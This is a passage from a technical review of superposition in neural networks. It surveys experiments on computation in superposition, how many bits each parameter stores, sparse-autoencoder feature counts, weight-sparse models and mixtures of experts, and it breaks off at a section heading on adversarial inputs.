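These formulas describe one construction, and its error estimates are deliberately pessimistic in places. The construction assumes that small disturbances can't switch on an inactive circuit, that the weights of different circuits are unrelated, and that each circuit uses only a small fraction of the neurons. A trained network might suppress the noise better. It might also share parts between similar circuits, which saves parameters but can make the errors add up instead of cancelling.

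*Rotations in Superposition*, a later post, tests the framework by setting the weights of a network by hand so that it performs many different rotations. A comment on it reports that the updated framework works when T(d/m)² is below 0.004. If the same limit applied to other circuits in a network of width 4,096, it would allow the following numbers:

| Circuit width d | Circuits with their own neurons | Circuits in superposition |
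|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | about 16,800 |
| 4 | 1,024 | about 4,200 |
| 8 | 512 | about 1,050 |
| 16 | 256 | about 260 |

With these numbers, superposition lets the network run eight times as many circuits of width 2, but almost no additional circuits of width 16. The gain is proportional to m/d, so it would be larger in wider networks. The limit comes from tests of one kind of circuit in fairly small networks, and other circuits may tolerate more or less noise.

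### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The best-studied test is an experiment in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025). The network had 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero at any one time, and was trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each. A direct connection carried x to the output, so the network's 50 neurons only had to compute the 100 ReLUs.

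The trained network had a lower loss than the obvious solution, which is to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly, with one neuron each, and ignore the other 50. It seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, though Braun and colleagues suspected its method might not depend on sparse inputs in the way superposition does. They couldn't settle this, and called the method "compressed computation" to avoid confusion with superposition.

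Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network represented its inputs along 100 fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space. These directions weren't quite orthogonal, so the direct connection mixed each input with a little of the others. To correct for this, the neurons had to produce ReLU(x) + Mx instead of ReLU(x), where M is a matrix of small numbers describing the mixing.

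When Bhagat and colleagues removed M from the target, the advantage disappeared for sparse inputs. A network trained with M lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without M. Making M larger improved the loss up to a point, and the neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 strongest directions of M. Their explanation is incomplete, because weights they derived from M alone beat the obvious solution but didn't match the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the results come from single training runs without error bars.

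The limit on linear readouts described earlier explains much of this. The network's output is a linear readout of 50 neurons, so whatever those neurons compute, it can explain at most half of the total variance of 100 uncorrelated outputs with equal variances. Computing 50 of the ReLUs perfectly reaches this limit. If each input is active 2% of the time, the squared error of this solution is within 1% of the lowest possible, so sharing neurons couldn't have reduced it noticeably. Adding Mx makes the outputs correlated, and 50 neurons can then explain more than half of their variance.

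### A different loss

*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the direct connection, which also removed the mixing, and changed the loss. With squared error, the network still learned only half of the functions. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. Every exponent above 2 that the paper tested, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

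Higher powers penalise large errors more. Suppose a network can either have an error of 1 on one function and none on another, or an error of 0.7 on both. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, so the two options are almost equally good. The fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.48, which clearly favours spreading the error across both functions.

The trained network gave each function a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron was part of the codes for 10 to 12 functions. Two functions shared about 0.6 neurons on average. To check that these codes matter, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one function produced onto the neurons of another. In every case, the network's strongest output was then that of the second function. They also replaced all the weights with a rule that needs only the list of codes and three numbers, which raised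 the loss by 13%. By comparison, a network that learned only half of the functions, but learned them perfectly, would have 28 times the loss of the trained network.

This looks like real sharing of neurons, and the codes resemble the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe a concurrent study in which Gibson also found binary codes, in a network that only had to identify which inputs were active. But the limit on linear readouts still applies, so the network's total squared error can't be noticeably lower than that of the obvious solution. The network makes many small errors across all the outputs, including those that should be zero, instead of large errors on half of the functions.

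A later layer with a threshold could remove such small errors. This may be why an older experiment by Elhage and colleagues found neurons being shared with ordinary squared error. Their network had to compute the absolute value of each input, which takes two ReLU neurons per input without sharing. It had fewer neurons than inputs, and it applied a ReLU to its outputs. Shi and colleagues describe how some neurons excited outputs they shouldn't have, while others pushed those outputs below zero, where the final ReLU set them to zero.

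Training doesn't always arrive at the solutions that theorists have designed. Adler and Shavit report that later work found their output channels in small networks trained on pairwise ANDs. But *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes dense circuits in networks trained to compute all pairs, whereas the designed solutions rely on weights that are mostly zero. Preliminary experiments in *Circuits in Superposition 2* suggest that noise affects which kind of solution training finds. Networks with a single computing layer spread each circuit over many neurons, but they used sparse connections when the inputs contained noise like that from earlier layers.

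Language models are not trained to minimise the squared or fourth-power error in each feature, and their layers feed into further non-linear layers. Training may therefore favour sharing neurons more than the squared-error experiments suggest, but nobody has shown how much language models share them. Even the network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons had 10,000 weights, or 100 for each function.

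## How much information does a parameter hold?

Trained transformers have stored between about half a bit and four bits of arbitrary information per parameter, depending on the data, the training and the definition of storage. Superposition affects how many features one activation can carry, but the weights still have to specify what each feature responds to and what effect it has, so superposition doesn't raise the limit on what the weights can store.

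### What one activation can distinguish

With unlimited precision, a single dimension could hold any number of on-off features as the binary digits of one number. Width alone therefore doesn't limit how many messages a layer can distinguish, as Shi and colleagues point out. Real activations have limited precision, which caps the number of distinguishable states no matter which directions the features use. In the running example of 4,096 dimensions, if each coordinate can take 256 distinguishable values, or 8 bits, the cap is 2³²⁷⁶⁸ states, or 32,768 bits.

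A million on-off features have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, far more than the layer has states. Sparsity rules out almost all of these patterns, so identifying the k active features out of n takes only about k log₂(n/k) bits. For n = 1,000,000 and k = 50, the formula gives 714 bits and the exact count is 782, about 2% of the layer's capacity in bits. Specifying one of 16 values for each active feature adds another 200 bits.

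If each feature had its own dimension, the layer could represent only 4,096 of the features, and at the same firing rate their on-off pattern would carry about 3 bits per input. Superposition raises this to nearly 800 bits, still far below the layer's ceiling of 32,768 bits.

A rare feature adds almost nothing to the average number of bits per input. Naming a feature that fires on one input in a billion takes about 30 bits when it fires, which averages out to about 0.00000003 bits per input.

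### What the weights have to specify

The 782 bits describe one input, and each new input produces a new activation. The weights stay the same for every input, so we have to count their information separately.

The counting argument for computed features also applies to facts. If a network has to answer N questions, and the right answer to each is an independent random choice from T options, its weights must hold at least N log₂ T bits. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, extend this argument to models that make mistakes. They subtract the remaining error, measured in bits, from this minimum.

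### Facts, random sequences and random labels

Allen-Zhu and Li then used the bound to measure how much trained models store. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The employer determined the place of work, and everything else was random. Leaving out names, this comes to 47.6 bits per person. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the datasets covered between 10,000 and 10 million people.

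When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. Models without feed-forward layers also came close to 2 bits, although earlier work had located much of a transformer's factual knowledge in those layers. With 100 presentations, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training, the models could also answer questions about the people in the biographies, so they hadn't just learned to recite the text.

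Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure using data with no structure. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048, so a token contains 11 bits, a sequence contains 704, and no rule can shorten it. They defined memorisation by how much a trained model helps compress the data. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, a code based on its predictions needs 1 bit for that token instead of 11, so the model has memorised 10 bits.

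Morris and colleagues trained models with between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters on datasets of increasing size. As the dataset grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They also trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to test predictions about how easily one can tell which texts a model was trained on.

Two other experiments gave much lower figures. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers to memorize random labels for short inputs, and measured about 0.8 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random 100-bit sequences to estimate about 0.5 bits per parameter for one-layer models and 1 bit for 12-layer models.

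### The smallest width that memorises a dataset

These experiments all found that storage grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, report what looks like a much better result. They searched for the smallest width at which a one-layer transformer could learn every fact in a dataset. Each fact linked a subject and a relation to a random object, in the form "Paris, capital of, France". Memorising 45 facts took an average width of 3.3, and 49,920 took a width of only 19. Over this range, the required width grew with the logarithm of the number of facts.

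This resembles the earlier result that the number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of parameters didn't grow logarithmically. Every subject and object had its own token, and the model learned a vector for each one. More facts therefore came with a larger table of vectors, which made up 99% of the parameters in the largest experiment. The 49,920 facts contain about 700,000 bits, more than the other 4,617 parameters could hold even at 32 bits each. Counting all parameters, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets, close to the figure from the biographies.

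Basareh and colleagues also varied the size of the table while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table had 48 times fewer rows and the required width rose to 45. Capacity works out from their numbers to about 2.2 bits per parameter in the first case and 1.8 in the second. So when the table could hold less, the rest of the network had to hold more, and the total number of parameters needed per bit changed only a little.

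A theorem by Kajitsuka and Sato seems to allow far denser storage. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it shows that a transformer with about √N parameters can memorise N yes-or-no labels. But N random labels contain N bits, so each parameter has to hold about √N bits. Memorising a million labels would take about a thousand parameters with a thousand bits each, which is far more precision than real networks use.

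### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the model had to store | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of 64 tokens | Every bit saved in predicting any token | about 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | Every bit saved in predicting names and facts | about 2, or 1 after shorter training |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, one token per entity | All facts, and only if every one is correct | 2.0 to 2.2 on larger datasets |
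| Song and Ye | One random label per input | Every bit saved in predicting the label | about 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random sequences of 100 bits | 100 bits for each sequence predicted with 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |

Training length matters, since ten times as many presentations doubled the storage in the biography experiments. It matters most when a model is nearly full. Song and Ye found that the time to memorise a dataset grew exponentially with the fraction of the model's estimated capacity that the dataset filled. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes through the data at 10% of capacity and about 3,100 at 50%. An experiment that stops early will therefore underestimate capacity. Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 presentations of each fact and tuned the training settings extensively. With less tuning, the same facts required much wider models.

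Higher numerical precision adds little storage. When Morris and colleagues trained with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, average storage rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained weights to 8 bits barely reduced storage, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Most of the bits in a 16-bit weight therefore hold no retrievable facts, though a coarse enough format does limit storage.

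The definitions also shift the figures in different directions. The count used by Nguyen and colleagues may be too high for sequences that barely pass, because predicting 90% of a random sequence's 100 bits correctly can correspond to as little as 53 bits of information. The count also leaves out partial knowledge of sequences that fail. Basareh and colleagues require perfect recall, so a model that misses a single fact doesn't count.

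Song and Ye adapted their definition from Morris and colleagues, so a difference in definitions can't explain the gap between 0.8 and 3.6. But Song and Ye's models learned one label per input instead of 64 tokens per sequence, and the architecture and training differed too. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much of the gap each explains. All the figures are lower bounds on what the weights could hold, since training may miss settings that store more.

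### Rare facts need as many bits as common ones

A feature that fires less often interferes proportionally less with other features, but it takes just as many bits to specify. Basareh and colleagues tested how frequency affects storage by using facts whose frequencies followed a power law. In their largest dataset of this kind, the most common fact appeared 12,480 times in each pass through the data and the rarest once. The width needed to memorise all the facts grew in much the same way as when every fact was equally common.

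Frequency affects which facts a model stores when it can't store them all. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on sequences whose frequencies followed a power law, and the models memorised them roughly in order from most to least common. The number memorised was proportional to the number of parameters.

A simple calculation shows why this order makes sense. Suppose that storing a fact takes b bits and lowers the loss by b bits whenever the fact comes up, which happens on a fraction q of inputs. Storing it then lowers the average loss by qb, or q per bit of storage. A full model therefore does best by storing the most common facts, down to some cutoff rate q*. Making room for a new b-bit fact means dropping b bits of facts near the cutoff, which raises the average loss by q*b regardless of how common the new fact is.

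The cost can still be tiny. By the estimate of Nguyen and colleagues, a 12-layer model with a million parameters would memorise about the 10,000 most common of their 100,000 sequences. The last of these makes up about 8 in a million training inputs. If the model replaced it with a 100-bit sequence that never came up, the average loss would rise by about 0.0008 bits per input. The sequences it hasn't memorised already add about 19 bits per input, so this is an increase of 0.004%. (This assumes that the model stores each sequence either completely or not at all.)

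A model with twenty times as many parameters would have room for all 100,000 sequences and could store one more without displacing anything. Storing an item therefore displaces others only when the model is full. Even then, the value displaced by one small item depends on the least valuable thing the model would otherwise store. For a large set of features, the total value displaced grows at least in proportion to the number of bits, and faster once the model has to drop more common facts.

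A model can fail to store a rare fact even when it has room. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much "junk" text. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the model's storage of useful facts by a factor of 20. When each appeared 1,000 times, the junk cut it by only a factor of 1.3, which suggests that much of the damage came from slower learning and not from a permanent loss of space. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text reduced the loss at 100 appearances from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

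Rarer sequences may also need fewer presentations. In the 12-layer models of Nguyen and colleagues, the number of presentations before memorisation fell roughly in inverse proportion to the 0.7th power of a sequence's frequency rank. The thousandth most common sequence appears a thousandth as often as the first, but by this formula it needs less than a hundredth as many presentations. This seems to be because models get better at memorising during training and encounter most rare sequences later. After a switch to a new dataset, the largest one-layer model memorised some sequences from a single presentation, but models trained on the new sequences forgot the old ones.

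### Rules in place of examples

Random data can only be stored item by item. Once a model reaches its limit on such data, it can add a new sequence only by losing an equal amount of information about others. With natural text, a model can instead learn one rule that replaces many stored examples, which frees some of the space they occupied.

Song and Ye trained models on division modulo a prime number, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. For the prime 113, the models saw half of the 12,656 possible problems during training. Memorising the answers to that half would take about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each, and memorising all the answers would take about twice as many. The smallest models to solve nearly all the problems, including the half they had never seen, had slightly fewer than 55,000 parameters.

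Basareh and colleagues found similar savings for facts with a logical structure. In one dataset, every relation worked in both directions, as with siblings, so one fact in each pair followed from the other. In another, one relation combined two others, as "grandmother of" combines "mother of" and "parent of". With 360 or more facts, models needed less width for either dataset than for random facts. But the saving disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, so models don't automatically find the more compact solution.

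Morris and colleagues looked for the same change in deduplicated web text. To separate memorised passages from general knowledge of language, they counted only what a model predicted better than a reference model trained on much more text. As the training set grew, memorisation first increased and then decreased. Performance on unseen text got worse as the amount of data approached the models' capacity, and improved quickly once the data exceeded it. With enough data, the models completed passages from their training text no more often than passages they had never seen. One explanation they offer is that a model without enough room for every passage has to share information between passages.

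Large language models are far beyond that point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.002 bits per token, so the model can store only a tiny part of its training text word for word. The figures from random data roughly estimate how much arbitrary content such a model could hold, but they don't measure how much of that capacity it uses or how much it could free by finding better rules.

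Some evidence suggests that large models run short of room for rare facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on about 1,300 factual questions, ranging from common knowledge to the work of little-known researchers. Across 93 models with published weights, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of the parameter count accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models were not detectably more accurate than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. Li concludes that better training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts.

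This fits the idea that rules, unlike unrelated facts, can be compressed. However, Li removed questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which by itself produces some of the correlation with model size. Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger models memorise from fewer presentations, so these models may know more rare facts partly because they learn faster, not only because they have more capacity.

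## Do features in large language models overlap, and do they compete?

There is good evidence that features overlap in parts of large language models, but much less evidence that they compete, in the sense that giving one feature more room makes others worse. Both claims are hard to test because nobody has a list of the features a language model uses. Researchers have instead compared language models with toy models, searched activations for candidate features, and trained models whose parts have less to share.

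### Loss and width

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of superposition in how a language model's loss falls as the model gets wider. Their toy networks had up to 10,240 features, widths from 8 to 1,024, and an average of one active feature per input. With ordinary weight decay, only common features kept their directions. Negative weight decay pushes the length of every direction towards 1, so every feature gets a direction.

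In the first case, which they call weak superposition, the loss depends on how common the missing features are. If the firing rate of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls with the width m roughly as 1/m^(α − 1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the firing rates do.

In the second case, strong superposition, the loss comes from overlaps and falls roughly as 1/m. The fitted exponents were 1.01 when the rates fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. The distribution mattered again only when α was above about 1.5.

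Liu and colleagues ran their test on real models from four openly released families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. A language model's last step multiplies its final activation by a matrix called the output head, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. They treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. This typically gives more than 50,000 features in at most a few thousand dimensions. No row had zero length, so they concluded that the models represent every token. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, which is in the range where the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. The mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

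They measured the models' loss on four collections of text and fitted it with the formula C/mᵃ plus a constant. The constant represents loss that doesn't depend on width, such as loss from the unpredictability of language, and it could differ for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. They also converted a published scaling law for another model family, Chinchilla, from parameters to width, which gave an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

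The evidence from the output head is weaker than it looks. A model's designers fix the size of its vocabulary, so 50,000 rows in a few thousand dimensions have to overlap regardless of training. Random rows would show the same trend with width. The head also contains no direction for a concept such as "this text is in French", which the model would have to represent in earlier layers.

The fitted exponent is hard to interpret because wider models also have more parameters. In these families the number of parameters grows roughly as m^2.5, so an exponent of 0.91 in width corresponds to about 0.36 in parameters. The fit doesn't show whether the loss falls because features interfere less, because the weights store more, or because the models are deeper. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how loss depends on depth alone, but they argue that designers roughly balance width against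 depth, so both sources of loss should fall at similar rates. The exponent also depends on the 16 fitted constants, since a higher estimate of the unavoidable loss makes the remaining loss seem to fall more steeply.

Other mechanisms can produce a similar exponent. Liu and colleagues mention a model in which many units perform the same task with independent noise, and the loss falls as 1/m when more units are averaged. This model mainly applies to networks with more parameters than they need. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output head but don't explain why loss falls in the network as a whole. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

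### What sparse autoencoders find

A sparse autoencoder searches for features inside a model without a predefined list. Its first half multiplies an activation by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a ReLU, which produces a long list of values called latents. Its second half approximates the original activation by adding up one learned direction per latent, each scaled by the latent's value. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents' values, which keeps most of them at zero. Each learned direction may correspond to a feature.

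In 2024, OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In the same year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* presented three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. It counts a latent as dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

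On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token. Some were quite specific. One fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and on images of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

Anthropic hasn't published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, but 12 million live latents are far more than any plausible width. Even if the autoencoder split every real feature into a hundred latents, there would still be about 120,000 features, probably many more than the layer has dimensions. This is the best evidence that a large model's internal activations contain more features than dimensions.

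The layer may not have 12 million features, because a larger dictionary may replace a single latent for French text with separate ones for French recipes, French news and French poetry. This can lower the reconstruction error whether or not the model uses them as separate features. A dictionary can also contain near-duplicates of the same direction. Shi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder can score well on standard tests while splitting features in this way. They also cite experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several tests. A latent with a clear description may therefore not be something the model uses. The evidence that the model uses a latent is stronger when turning it up or down changes the output in the expected way, as researchers found for some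 latents in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The count may also be too low. The dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance of the activations unexplained. Some of this residue, which researchers call "dark matter", probably comes from errors in the latents' values or from structure that doesn't fit a sum of sparse directions, but some may be features that the dictionaries missed. In the extreme case where the whole residue consisted of missed features as strong as the ones found, about 160 of them would be active on a typical token. If each fired on only one token in a million, there would have to be 160 million of them.

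### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

An autoencoder learns to reduce its average error, and a latent for a concept helps only when that concept comes up. When latents are limited, training usually favours common concepts, or finer divisions of them, over rare ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a systematic relationship between how frequent a concept is and how large a dictionary has to be to include a latent for it. A missing latent for a rare concept is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no feature for it.

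This problem is made worse by counting a latent as dead if it doesn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of being counted as dead, and one that fires once in a billion has a 99% chance. Even if the dictionary contains latents for very rare features, the 12 million live latents therefore exclude almost all of them. Those features would be the most informative about whether very rare features take up almost no capacity.

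Later dictionaries seem to face the same problem. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) mention in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that Anthropic was already training cross-layer transcoders with tens of millions of features. These are dictionaries that reproduce what a model's layers compute instead of only rewriting their activations. The researchers worry that they will ultimately need billions of features.

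### Connections that nobody needs

Overlapping directions also affect the weights between layers. Suppose a layer's weights connect feature A to feature B in the next layer with strength 1. If feature C has an overlap of 0.1 with A, the same weights also connect C to B with strength 0.1. If B has an overlap of 0.1 with feature D, the weights also connect A to D with strength 0.1 and C to D with strength 0.01. Olah and colleagues call these unintended connections interference weights. With a million features in each layer, a single intended connection creates about a trillion others, nearly all tiny.

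Olah and colleagues demonstrate interference between features with a ReLU network that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. One can think of the network as copying each feature from one layer to the next through those 20 dimensions. Ideally it would have 100 connections, one from each feature to itself. The trained network has up to 10,000, because almost every feature also affects the others through connections called interference weights. When they trained a second network from a different random start, each feature's connection to itself was strongly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

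The same pattern had appeared in a real, though very small, language model. Olah and colleagues describe earlier work on a one-layer transformer, where some of the connections between sparse-autoencoder features and output tokens made sense but many didn't. Comparing two such models gave a scatter plot much like the one from the toy networks. For one feature, which responded to base64 (a way of writing data as text), some connections that made sense were weaker than some that didn't, so ignoring weak connections would remove some real ones.

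A better test is to delete a connection between two features and measure how the loss changes. The connection was useful if the loss rises, and probably interference if it falls or stays the same. Testing every connection in a large model is impractical, since 10 million features in each of two layers have 100 trillion possible connections, but Olah and colleagues suggest trying the test on small samples. They present all of this as preliminary work that readers should treat with low confidence. They also mention a hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

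### Training a model to share less

If sharing helps a model, preventing it should make the model perform worse or need more compute. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, so a model was less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

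The resulting models were much easier to break down into circuits. For 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues removed as much of each model as they could while keeping task performance above a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models (ones without forced zeros) with a similar overall loss. In one task, the model had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The four main components of the circuit for this task had only 41 connections to the rest of the network, nine of which the circuit used. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the non-zero weights in such models have an understandable role on their own, which isn't true of dense models.

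According to Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. Other inefficiencies contribute to this gap, so it isn't a clean measure of what superposition saves. Without special software, the hardware multiplies by all the zeros, so a model with one non-zero weight in 1,000 performs about 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. The training method also leaves many neurons permanently inactive and searches inefficiently for the best weights to keep. The gap may be much smaller when measured in non-zero weights instead of computation.

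In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread across several neurons that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful even under these conditions, or that the models may have been too narrow, with thousands of dimensions compared with the millions of latents in sparse autoencoders.

### Do mixtures of experts superpose less?

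Many recent language models use only some of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. In an ordinary layer every neuron runs on every token, so a neuron dedicated to one rare feature would waste computation almost all the time. In a mixture of experts, a neuron runs only when the router selects its expert. Dedicated neurons therefore waste less computation, so in theory the model should superpose features less.

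Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction with toy models of 100 features. The ordinary network had 20 dimensions, and the mixtures divided the same 20 among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary network represented the most features per dimension, and the number fell towards one as the number of experts grew. But the ordinary network also had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. Its lower loss isn't surprising, because the mixtures used only four or five of their 20 dimensions on any one input. Chaudhari and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their results apply to real language models.

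Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) ran the most relevant test on real models in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They trained linear probes on 12 language models to identify 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code, using only a few neurons at a time. If a probe can identify a concept from a single neuron, that neuron probably isn't very polysemantic. In mixtures of experts, one neuron was often nearly enough, while probes on ordinary models usually needed several. The difference was larger in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts for each token. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than an ordinary model from the same family that uses 7 billion.

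These comparisons favour mixtures of experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues searched every layer and every expert for the best neurons, so models with more experts had more chances to contain a suitable one. They also tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it, which were already partly sorted. More importantly, the probes measured how well concepts line up with single neurons, and this can change even when the overlap between the features' directions stays the same, as it did in the rotated two-neuron layer. The study therefore supports the prediction about polysemantic neurons more directly than the one about superposition.

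Features may also share whole experts. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 latents that best predicted when the router would choose each expert. They then sorted descriptions of the latents into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 latents would all fall into one group, while 20 random latents would cover about 16.6. Experts averaged 11.3 groups in one layer of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one layer of OLMoE. So most experts seem to handle many unrelated subjects, though their latents have a little more in common than random ones.

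Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations for why related features are spread over different experts. Unrelated features rarely fire together, so they interfere less when they share an expert than related features would. Training also penalises routers that use some experts much more than others. If a batch of text covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts to keep them equally busy. Only the first explanation involves interference, but both would produce the same grouping by meaning.

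### From overlap to competition

Overlapping features don't necessarily compete, even if they share weights. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that has to double two features. If the features point in opposite directions along one dimension, a single weight of 2 doubles both. Another of their toy models had two groups of 100 features each, and features from different groups never fired together. The connections between the groups varied more than those within them, and some were very large and negative. These negative connections do no harm, because the ReLU removes their effect on inactive features.

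The most direct test of competition would be to change how much room one feature gets, keep everything else the same, and measure how well the model can still use the other features. None of the experiments above does this in a language model, so their evidence for competition is indirect.

The toy networks of Liu and colleagues show a form of competition, in which training gave better directions to the features that mattered most for the average loss, at the expense of the rest. Under strong superposition every feature had a direction. The more common features, at most about m²/2 of them, had directions slightly longer than 1 and overlaps close to the smallest possible. Rarer features had shorter directions and larger overlaps on average, and Liu and colleagues describe them as squeezed together so that they disturb the common ones less.

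The main evidence for competition in language models is that extra width seems to lower the loss. If it does so by reducing interference, then extra capacity is useful, and the allocation rule of Scherlis and colleagues implies that features sharing space compete for it. The fit to the four open families is consistent with this but can't separate the effect of width from that of the number of parameters, though the weight-sparse models come closer to doing so. When Gao and colleagues widened these models while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed, the loss fell and the circuits became smaller, which suggests that lack of space had been making the models worse. But a wider model also has more possible positions for its non-zero weights, and those positions can store information, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate interference.

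The strength of competition depends heavily on how many features are active at once, which researchers don't know for any large model. The layer in the running example, with 50 features active at once, is about eight times its critical width. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet suggest larger numbers. If a layer of the same width had 12 million equally common features, with 300 active at once, the same formula would give a critical width of about 3,200. Representing one more average feature would then add about three quarters as much to the loss as ignoring it. The number of active latents partly reflects the penalty used to train the autoencoder, so 300 isn't a measurement of the model's active features. But a sixfold increase in active features is enough to take a layer from having plenty of room to being nearly full.

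### From open models to frontier models

Features very probably overlap in the most capable current models too, because these models also have to represent far more concepts than any practical layer has dimensions. There is also evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic offered to the public, but that model dates from March 2024 and the evidence covers only one layer.

Estimates of competition are less likely to apply to frontier models. Liu and colleagues note that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth. They therefore expect the loss of models above 70 billion parameters to depend more on how well the layers process information than on width. The weight-sparse models are much further from frontier scale. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable.

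Mixtures of experts complicate the comparison further. Two features that use different experts can't interfere inside those experts, but they may still overlap in the activation vector that the model passes from layer to layer, because all the experts read from and write to it. Herbst and colleagues probed neurons inside the experts and didn't measure overlap in the shared vector. A larger model may have more room in that vector, but it probably also represents more features, so we can't tell from its size alone how strongly its features compete.

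## What does interference cost on unusual inputs?

Interference can do far more damage on unusual inputs than a network's average loss suggests, because the average weights each error by how often it occurs. An input that never comes up in training adds nothing to the loss, however badly the network handles it. Most of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, the extreme case in which someone slightly alters an input to make a network fail.

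### Many small pushes

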